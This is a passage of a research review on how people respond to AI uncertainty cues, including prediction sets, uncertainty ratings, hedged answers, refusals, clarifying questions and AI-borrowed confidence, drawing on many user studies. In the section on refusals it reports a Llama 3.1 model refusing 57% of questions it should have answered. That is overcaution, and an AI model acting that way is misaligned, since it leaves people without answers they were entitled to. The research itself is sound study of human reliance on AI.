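A system can also show a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers. With conformal prediction, the length of the list varies from case to case, and a list of eight answers suggests more uncertainty than a list of one.

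*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial of conformal sets, which are lists of possible answers that vary in length. People who saw these sets were more accurate than people who saw lists of a fixed length. Since both kinds of list contained the true answer equally often, the advantage plausibly came from the varying length.

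Conformal sets may not help people more than simpler advice does. In another 2024 experiment, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked people to label images. On easy images, people who saw conformal sets did no better, and sometimes worse, than people who saw only the model's top answer or its top few answers. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those in the model's training data, where the model was least reliable, especially when the sets were small.

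People can also misuse a set by choosing an answer outside it. If the sets contain the true answer 95% of the time and a person goes outside them in 10% of cases, at least half of those choices must be wrong. In a study with 2,751 participants, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people performed better when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any answer. Restricting people to the set suits tasks in which they know nothing that the model doesn't, but a pharmacist who knows that a patient has just changed tablets should be able to choose an answer outside it.

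### Whether it matters why the AI is unsure

A range or a set shows how unsure a system is but not why, and knowing why could in principle help. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that predictions about Alzheimer's disease are uncertain both because test measurements vary (aleatoric uncertainty) and because patients miss visits and scans (epistemic uncertainty). A doctor might fill a gap in the data by ordering a scan.

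Holstein and colleagues tested whether people's reliance on AI advice depends on why the AI is uncertain. In their first experiment, 80 people in the US estimated the prices of twelve houses, saw a range from an AI system, and could then revise their estimates. The narrowest range extended 3% either side of the AI's estimate, and the widest extended 90%. Half the participants were told that the uncertainty came from variation in the data, and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone first completed a tutorial and had to pass a test on it.

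People relied less on the AI's advice as the range widened. This was sensible, because the researchers had made the AI's estimates less accurate when the range was wider. Reliance fell about one and a half times as steeply when the uncertainty came from the AI's lack of knowledge as when it came from variation in the data, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Whether a person's first estimate already lay inside the AI's range mattered more. When it did, people moved much less towards the middle of the range, and its width made hardly any difference. They had little reason to move, since the advice was consistent with what they already thought. Wide ranges contain more first estimates than narrow ones, so average reliance would fall as ranges widened even if people ignored the width. Holstein and colleagues accounted for this and found that wide ranges still reduced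 reliance among people whose first estimates lay outside them.

In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of sixteen apartments. All of them saw a range, and half also saw a separate rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The ratings did not significantly change average reliance, which was 0.48 without ratings and 0.45 with them. When both ratings were very low, people moved 88% of the way to the AI's estimate on average. When both were very high, they moved 18% of the way on average, and in at least half of those decisions they did not move at all. The two kinds of uncertainty did not have significantly different effects at any level. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the ratings rejected highly uncertain advice more often than people who saw only the range.

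In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 participants predicted health insurance costs. They relied less on advice that came with either kind of uncertainty than on advice that came with none, and uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced reliance more. There was a weak trend in the opposite direction in the first house-price experiment, so the two studies together don't show that one kind consistently reduces reliance more.

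The effect of showing uncertainty also depended on how much uncertainty people saw. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), which appears to describe the same insurance experiment, reported that high uncertainty lowered trust but low uncertainty raised it above its level for advice alone.

Participants may have been right to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike in these tasks. They could only revise a number, and if two ranges are equally wide and equally reliable, the reason for the width shouldn't affect how much someone revises it. The reason would matter if participants could pay for a survey of the house or ask for more records. An experiment that offered this choice would better test whether people benefit from knowing the source of the uncertainty.

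### Showing where the doubt lies

A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, some much more doubtful than others, and one percentage for the whole answer doesn't show which ones are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether people do better when they can see which parts are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

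Each of the four groups had 48 people. The first saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the words of the answer shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
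|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One overall score | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of claims | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The shaded words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the extra right decisions and the extra wrong ones cancelled out. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same increase in agreement would have raised accuracy by three to four points. A display that makes people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right, can therefore look useless or helpful depending on how accurate the AI is.

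Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the warnings increased agreement by reassuring people about parts of the answer. Readers may have taken a few dark words as a sign that the software had checked all the others and found nothing wrong. But word probabilities partly measure the choice of wording, so a false sentence may have no dark words. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

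The benefit of marks probably also depends on what they measure. Holstein and colleagues cite a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighting code that was likely to contain errors made programmers more efficient, but highlighting code to which the model had given a low probability had no benefit. Knowing which code may need changing is more useful than knowing where the model might have written something else.

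The medical experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how their scores were produced. The overall score and the diagram's scores came from the model's written estimates, though the researchers adjusted those in the diagram. The shading came from word probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail needs its own method. But a plainer diagram, or shading based on better estimates, might have had different effects.

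### When a display replaces checking

The diagram of claims did not raise agreement, but it reduced outside checking. With the diagram, people clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also said more often they had based their decision on the AI.

A chatbot might show the woman with the sore back a diagram like this. The central claim is that she can take the painkiller, with two arguments for it and one against, and a percentage beside each. She weighs the arguments and notices that the objection looks weak. This feels like checking and can expose a bad inference, but the same model produced every argument and percentage. If it has learned something false about her tablets, the error may appear in the diagram with a low uncertainty score, and she would need the leaflet or a pharmacist to find it.

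A single label can have a similar effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded that she wouldn't need to check for herself. Others thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A reader who thinks 85% means the answer has been checked has less reason to look further than one who takes it as a 15% chance of error.

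Less checking isn't always worse, and the diagram may have helped people choose when to search the web. Those who saw it searched on about 34% of the questions that the AI had got wrong but only 16% of those it had got right. People who weren't shown the AI's uncertainty showed no clear difference between the two. But people who saw the diagram were no more accurate, and they still accepted about half of the wrong answers. Checking was also hard for people without medical training. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

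The experiment also doesn't show why people with the diagram checked less. In the main analysis, the displays did not affect people's confidence in the AI's answers, but in a follow-up analysis, that confidence was highest with the diagram and lowest with no display. The diagram may have made people trust the AI more, or it may have satisfied their wish to check without changing their trust.

### Labels and percentages on chatbot answers

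Warren and colleagues tested simpler displays on a much larger sample of 5,151 US adults who used AI. They showed people a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer appeared on its own or with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or source icons. Some answers with source icons also had a sentence that expressed high or low confidence.

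Displaying high rather than low confidence raised people's ratings of the answers' accuracy only slightly, from 3.62 to 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. People also rated right answers barely higher than wrong ones, at 3.78 and 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times the correct one. So most readers could not judge the answers well themselves, and they still thought an answer was probably accurate when warned that confidence in it was low.

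The form of the display made little difference. Initial trust was slightly higher with labels or source icons than with percentages, and ratings were often no different from those of people who saw no indicator. In the interviews, however, most people had said they preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. People may therefore ask for a display that has little effect on them.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, trust depended on whether the chatbot had been correct, and the type of display no longer had a significant effect. Trust fell more after high-confidence displays than after low-confidence ones, so a developer who overstates a chatbot's confidence may lose more of users' trust when they discover an error. Each participant saw only one screenshot and gave ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the displays would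 have changed what people did.

### Helping people act on the doubt

Showing uncertainty in several parts of a long answer can give readers more to check than they have time for. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked twelve people to think aloud as they read long answers and to highlight whatever seemed uncertain. Readers doubted single words, whole passages and the connections between claims, though some couldn't tell whether they felt uncertain. Both very specific details and vague explanations made them suspicious.

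Mei and colleagues then built a tool that groups doubtful material into items to inspect and ranks them by priority. For each item, it helps people judge the doubt and suggests ways to respond. Eighteen people used both this tool and a simpler display of confidence cues, and could do only a limited amount of checking. With the tool, they checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and reported a lower workload. The sample was small, but the approach addresses a weakness of the other displays, which mostly left people to work out what to do about a low score.

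People sometimes have only seconds to judge how certain an AI system is. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, had 26 people cross a street in virtual reality as a self-driving car approached. In every trial, the car stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. In some trials, a screen on the front read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In others, the car braked unevenly to signal uncertainty, slowing sharply, speeding up and then stopping.

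People preferred the screen, found it clearer and felt safer with it. They also viewed the car more favourably when it showed higher confidence. The uneven braking was ambiguous, especially when confidence was low. But the percentages did not come from a real detection system, and the car stopped every time, so crossing was equally safe at 20% and 90%. The experiment shows that pedestrians can notice and interpret a number on a car, but not whether the number would help them avoid one that fails to stop. A pedestrian who sees 20% beside a green crossing also has to decide which to believe, and a clear instruction to wait might be more useful to her.

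## Experiments with hedges, questions and refusals from AI systems

A chatbot can express doubt without a chart or a percentage by hedging its answer, asking the user for more information, or declining to answer. Researchers have run experiments on all three, and they usually chose when the doubt would appear rather than letting a model decide.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer unaided. Most participants saw replies attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these replies, almost unchanged, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong. Participants could follow the links in a reply or search the web before answering.

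One group saw replies that began with a plain "yes" or "no". In a second group, half the replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group worked without the AI.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
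|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 81% | 3.95 | 64% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 3.66 | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 3.80 | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | – | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and confidence and raised accuracy, compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ clearly on any of these measures, so the results don't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

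The gain in accuracy came from questions that the AI got wrong. People who saw plain answers got 33% of these questions right, while people without the AI got 65%. People did best without the AI, as one would expect given that it was right only half the time.

### Why "I" might matter

"I'm not sure" suggests a fault in the speaker, while "it's not clear" suggests that the evidence is poor. Participants' explanations of the hedges fit this difference. About 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting sources or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future than either of the other two groups that saw it. Gaertig and Simmons found a similar reaction to human advisers who said they were "not sure".

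First-person hedges may also make people warier of a system's unhedged replies, as we would expect if these hedges lower people's opinion of the whole system. When an unhedged reply was wrong, people in the first-person group got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% both in the impersonal group and among people who never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only the replies that contained them. Agreement in that group was 85% for unhedged replies and 71% for hedged ones, while the drop in the first-person group was smaller and could be due to chance. These comparisons are rough because they come from separate statistical models and each person saw only a few replies of each kind.

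Few participants thought the system was hedging to protect itself or its developer. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 said the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because its sources conflicted. A handful mentioned liability or rules against giving medical advice. So participants did not readily think of the motives that politeness theory attributes to human speakers, though people might think of them more often when a chatbot is discussing their own symptoms.

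### Hedges in the wrong places

Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, so they appeared equally often on right and wrong answers. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the reply was wrong and lowered it by 3 when it was right. For impersonal hedges, the figures were 15 and 12. Because half of the replies were wrong, even random hedges helped on balance. If the system had been right 90% of the time and the effects had stayed the same, random hedges would have lowered people's accuracy on the hedged replies by about 2 points for first-person hedges and 9 for impersonal ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether poorly placed hedges would help users of a fairly accurate chatbot.

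The experiment also can't show what happens when a chatbot hedges every answer. Each participant in the hedged groups saw four replies with a hedge and four without, so the hedge could mark some answers as more doubtful than others. It couldn't do this if every reply started with "I'm not sure". Users might then distrust all the answers or stop noticing the hedges, and eight questions in one session are too few to find out which.

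### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Hedges should help more if they appear when the model is actually unsure. Steyvers and colleagues looked at this in their study of what people think LLMs know. As the first section described, people who read the models' default explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities on the same questions.

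In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had told the models to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and the hedge.

People's estimates of the chance that an answer was right rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure" and with each increase in the length of the explanation. But people who read long explanations, of a hundred words, were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the answer and a hedge (0.54 compared with 0.57).

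The researchers varied the wording separately from the model's confidence, then kept only the judgements in which the two happened to agree, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a single well-chosen hedge. But it can't show how people would respond once they had learned that a system's hedges were reliable, because no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

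Although matched wording improved people's estimates, it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. People gave these answers after seeing the model's. They mostly lacked specialist knowledge, so they could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually could not find a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

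Kim's participants could search the web, which may be why hedges made them more accurate. The multiple-choice test also had no option to abstain, though abstaining is often the right response to doubt. The woman with the sore back can choose not to take the tablet, so a hedge could help her even if she knows nothing about drug interactions.

The models in this study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are old, but people probably still respond to long explanations in the same way.

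*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites a study, *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), in which medium levels of expressed uncertainty increased trust. This can be consistent with the steady rise in people's estimates from "not sure" to "sure", because a user can think better of a source for admitting some doubt and still consider the particular answer less likely to be right.

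### The same hedge in another language

Most of these experiments were in English, and a translated hedge may not have the same effect. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The researchers took most of these openings from a test of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024.

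| Language | Relied on strongly worded openings | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated share both wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

People relied more on openings in Japanese than in English, whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong. The same people read both languages, so Japanese speakers being more trusting in general can't explain the difference. Rathi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary speech. If "I think" is the normal way to state a fact, a listener has less reason to treat it as a warning.

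GPT-4o followed these norms. When the researchers told it to include an expression of confidence, 59% of the expressions it used in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4% in English. A developer who only counted hedges would conclude that Japanese users were getting more warning, even though each hedge discouraged them less from relying on the answer.

The last column is the product of the two before it, so it is an estimate and not a count of people who relied on wrong answers. The error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. The estimate covers only strongly worded answers, so it leaves out any protection Japanese users get from a model that gives fewer such answers.

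### Refusing to answer

A refusal can't mislead anyone about the answer, but it leaves the user without one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 US adults 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in October 2025. Half of the answers were correct and half were deliberately false.

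The system never refused in one group, refused twice in each of two groups and refused four times in each of another two. In each pair, one group saw only a sentence such as "I'm unable to answer that question." The other also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false answers, and least with refusals. Satisfaction with unexplained refusals was about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving a reason raised it to 1.9 when the system refused twice. When the system refused four times, a reason raised it only to 1.4, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. People who have already heard several reasons may not find another one helpful.

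Nahar and colleagues emphasise that people preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. Participants did not know which answers were false. They rated the accuracy of all answers at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and rated correct answers about 0.8 higher than false ones, so the false ones must have averaged roughly 3.1. It can be reasonable to prefer an answer that seems about as likely to be right as wrong over no answer, at least when nothing is at stake.

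Participants rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate, and no more confident, than those of the system that never refused. They showed no sign of inferring that a system that sometimes refuses is more careful, and so more credible when it does answer.

Participants in this experiment were right not to infer that the systems that refused had a stricter standard for answering. The refusals did not replace doubtful answers, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. The result suggests that people don't make this inference automatically, but participants never learned which answers were right, so we can't tell whether they would notice if refusals did remove mistakes. For now, a developer whose model answers only when it is at least 90% sure should probably tell users so, since they may not infer it.

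Refusals did not lower people's overall rating of the system, except among people who strongly disliked uncertainty. These people rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher on a 5-point scale. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. A developer who removed refusals to please them would expose them to more false answers, which they are less able than others to spot.

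When AI systems refuse too often, users also lose correct answers, which satisfaction ratings don't measure. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a large Llama 3.1 model had the lowest rate of false statements among the answers it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

The experiment did not record what people would do after a refusal. Someone who rates the refusal 1 out of 5 and then calls a pharmacist may end up better off than someone who gets an answer she likes.

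### Asking a question first

An uncertain system can also ask for the information it lacks, which is worthwhile when the reply could change its advice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied what happens after the user has replied. They asked 180 people to evaluate an assistant's plans for three everyday tasks, including buying a smart lock and organising a trip to New York. Each task had three firm requirements.

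The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. GPT-5 had drafted the questions, and LLMs had also written the plans in advance. Two of each person's three plans broke one of the task's requirements. For example, the assistant might ask a user whether she would rather install the lock herself. If she says yes, the plan recommends a lock she can install, but the lock will take two weeks to arrive and the task requires installation within one.

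| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading each plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People were more satisfied with the assistant that asked questions, and they mostly didn't think that answering took much extra effort. They also spent less time on the plans, but this leaves out the time spent answering the questions, so the whole conversation may not have been any shorter. The main drawback was that people checked the plans less and accepted more faulty ones.

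People were more likely to miss a fault in a plan when the assistant had asked about the faulty part. They accepted 60% of these plans, compared with 43% of plans with a fault elsewhere. When they could say what they wanted changed, they named the fault in 23% of the plans where the assistant had asked about the faulty part and in 37% of the others.

Answering a question about who will do the installation may make people feel that installation is settled, even though they haven't discussed when it will happen. Another explanation is that this part of the plan matched the preference they had just stated, while the assistant chose at random in the part it hadn't asked about. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because the questions also made the plans fit people's wishes better, so some of the extra acceptance was justified. People asked for changes to suit their preferences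 on 11% of plans after the questions, compared with 19% without them.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often plans are faulty and how serious the faults are. Two thirds of the plans in the experiment were faulty. If the effects were the same for a set of 100 plans of which 95 were sound, the questions would lead people to accept about 14 more sound plans and fewer than one more faulty plan. That may be worthwhile when the plan is for a smart lock, but less so when it is for a combination of medicines.

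The questions had no clear effect on ratings of trust, even though people accepted the assistant's plans more often. A developer who measured only trust and satisfaction would see that satisfaction rose but miss that people checked less.

### What each form tells the user and demands of them

None of these experiments compared hedges, refusals and questions on the same task, and they measured different outcomes. But the three forms differ in what information they give the user and how much work they leave the user to do.

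| Form | What the user learns | What the user has to do | What happens if she does nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | An answer, and that it may be wrong | Decide whether to check, and find another source | She has only a doubtful answer to act on |
| Refusal | That the system won't answer, and perhaps why | Find the whole answer elsewhere | She has no answer and may miss a benefit |
| Question | Which missing fact could change the answer | Know the fact, supply it and check the reply | She gets no answer, or one based on a guess |

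In the earlier case, the 90% chance that the tablet is safe is an average of 99% for people with healthy kidneys and 81% for people with impaired ones. If the chatbot says "I'm not sure, but it seems safe", the woman can't tell whether her own chance is above her threshold of 95.2%. A refusal protects her from a bad gamble, but the same refusal would deny relief to her neighbour, who should take the tablet even if his chance is 81%. Asking about her kidneys would settle whether she should take the tablet, if she knows the answer.

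Asking her a question wouldn't help if the chatbot was unsure because of a lack of research on a new drug. It should then give its estimate with a hedge or refer her to a pharmacist. Hedges are hardest to use for people who have no other source to consult, as the multiple-choice experiment showed, so a hedge would be more useful if the chatbot also told her whom to ask. None of the refusals that Nahar and colleagues tested suggested a next step.

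The chatbot can also combine the forms by asking about her kidneys, answering based on her reply, and adding that it hasn't checked the painkiller against her other medicines. Zheng and colleagues recommend such notes, which state what the system has checked and what remains uncertain, but have not tested them. They warn that just marking a subject as "covered" could make people check it even less.

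## Experiments on users' own confidence and on learning from experience

The woman with the sore back may have her own opinion about the painkiller, and some sense of how far to trust that opinion. She may ignore a chatbot that calls the combination safe if she is sure she remembers a doctor's warning, or phone a pharmacist if she is unsure. An AI system can change how sure she feels without teaching her anything about medicines.

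### Borrowed confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the US to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. Everyone made 40 predictions alone, then 40 alongside an AI system, then 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each. In the middle stage, they gave their own prediction and confidence rating before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%. People were right about 64% of the time without help.

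In the middle stage, people's average confidence moved towards the AI's. Some who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI did not simply make everyone surer. When people worked alone again, the gap between their confidence and the AI's widened a little but stayed smaller than at the start. Their accuracy did not change. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or made it while they watched.

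Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Their confidence shifted less toward the AI's, and in the last stage the gap between the two was no longer clearly different from the gap at the start. Among participants who didn't get this feedback, the shift persisted. Li and colleagues suggest that feedback kept people's confidence closer to their own record.

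The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The experiment had no group that worked alone throughout, so part of the change may have come from practice. People whose first ratings are unusually high or low also tend to give more typical ones later, whatever happens in between.

Moving towards the AI's confidence made most participants' calibration worse. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI. If someone is right 64% of the time, for example, and working with the AI raises her average confidence from 72% to 78%, her overconfidence grows from 8 to 14 points. The AI's 80% confidence was accurate for the AI but too high for her. But moving towards the AI improved calibration for the 25 people who were overconfident and more confident than the AI.

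Borrowed confidence matters for any system that uses people's confidence to decide whose judgment to follow. In one version of the experiment, the software chose whichever prediction came with more confidence. If a person is 70% sure of one answer and the AI is 75% sure of the other, the software chooses the AI's answer. If borrowed confidence brings the person to 78%, the software chooses the person's answer, even though they know no more than before. People with worse calibration had lower joint accuracy in this version (a correlation of −0.43), though a correlation can't show that borrowed confidence caused the errors.

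### Confidence that the AI never stated

Many AI systems give answers without a confidence figure, so people infer one. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied these inferences in seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 people each. In most of them, participants watched an agent make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. They believed that one agent was a person and the other a robot or an algorithm, but the same process generated both agents' choices, so both were equally accurate and fast.

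| What the agent judged | Average confidence attributed to a person | Average confidence attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which image hid a faint pattern (robot, human-like behaviour) | 46 | 54 |
| The same (robot, machine-like behaviour) | 52 | 64 |
| The same ("computer algorithm", machine-like behaviour) | 48 | 57 |
| Which country had the larger or smaller population | 59 | 63 |
| Which emotion a face showed | 70 | 70 |

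People attributed more confidence to the AI on every task except judging emotions, where the overall difference was negligible. In another experiment, participants made the choices themselves and then received advice. When the advice differed from their choice, they changed their answer more often if the advice came from an algorithm.

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be better at tasks such as detecting patterns. To test this, they first showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The two then performed equally well, but participants still rated the previously better one's confidence at 59 and the other's at 55. Expectations about accuracy therefore affect how confident people think an algorithm is.

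It is reasonable to expect more of an algorithm trained for the task, and in the first experiment the gap shrank as people watched. But the results suggest that when a developer leaves out a confidence figure, users may attribute more confidence to the algorithm than to a person who gave the same answer.

Users may also take speed as a sign of confidence. Participants judged faster choices to be more confident, and in the first experiment this effect was stronger for the robot. Speed is a useful sign in people, who tend to hesitate when unsure, but a chatbot's delay may have more to do with busy servers or the length of the reply.

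### When people stop saying "I don't know"

An AI's answer can also affect whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model almost always answered incorrectly.

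In the first experiment, people could query the model live, and about 10% of requests failed. The later experiments used recorded replies. In the last three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fifth experiment, the AI's reply appeared automatically beside each question.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
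|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (live AI) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second (recorded replies) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (automatic replies), no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth (automatic replies), money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

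In every experiment, people with access to the AI almost never declined to answer, whether they asked for its reply or were simply shown it. The third experiment asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. When no money was at stake, the average rating was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. Asking for a rating may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why those without the AI declined less often in this experiment than in the others.

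In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, wrong answers rose from 55% of all responses without the AI to 89% with it. About half of the additional wrong answers replaced "I don't know", and the rest replaced right answers that people would have given on their own.

The groups that saw the recorded replies and had no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, close to what they would have scored by copying every reply. One of the 18 replies, that the turtle in *Momo* is green, matched an answer the researchers accepted, and another (a white football kit with blue trim) partly did, so someone who copied them all would have scored between 6% and 11%.

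### What money changed

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% sure. Even people without the AI answered too often. In the third experiment, 42% of the answers they gave for money were right, compared with 18% for people with the AI. At those rates, the average person would lose about 7 cents on the six questions without the AI and 38 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that money would make people abstain more often and that the AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported the hypothesis (p = 0.31, 0.51 and 0.78). In the fourth experiment, for example, money raised abstention by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 with it.

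A difference that is not statistically significant could still be real, and the comparison also depends on the scale. Abstention more than quadrupled among people who had the AI, rising 6 points from about 2% to 8%. The 9-point rise among people without it, from 32% to 41%, was an increase of less than a third. Money therefore had a larger relative effect on people who had the AI, though they still abstained far less often.

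Money also made people use the AI less. They asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions in the third experiment, compared with 5.4 without money, and on 4.5 rather than 5.3 in the fourth. Their share of right answers rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. People in the fifth experiment always saw the AI's reply but still got more questions right with money, which suggests that they rejected the reply more often. The researchers did not record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere.

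### Why these experiments do not measure ordinary harm

In most studies, it is hard to tell whether people rely on an AI too much, because following good advice is sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by making the advice wrong. This isolated the effect of having an answer available, since people who stopped saying "I don't know" could not have done so because the AI had given them the right answer.

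People were not necessarily foolish to accept the answer, because they did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and many may have found chatbots reliable before. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered the question about Monica's vehicle incorrectly, but were often right on the other five questions.

The harm from copying depends on how often the AI is right. Under the payment rule in the third experiment, someone who copied every answer would do as well as the average person without the AI if the AI were right about 44% of the time, and better if it were right more often. The AI's accuracy in the experiments was close to zero, so the fall from 28% to 10% doesn't estimate what happens in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as far when the advice is usually right.

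In the recorded replies, the AI also gave its wrong answers without hedging. For example, it said that Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would have been more willing to admit that they didn't know if the AI had hedged or refused to answer.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In one puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others.

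People chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first of three experiments, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people who worked alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time.

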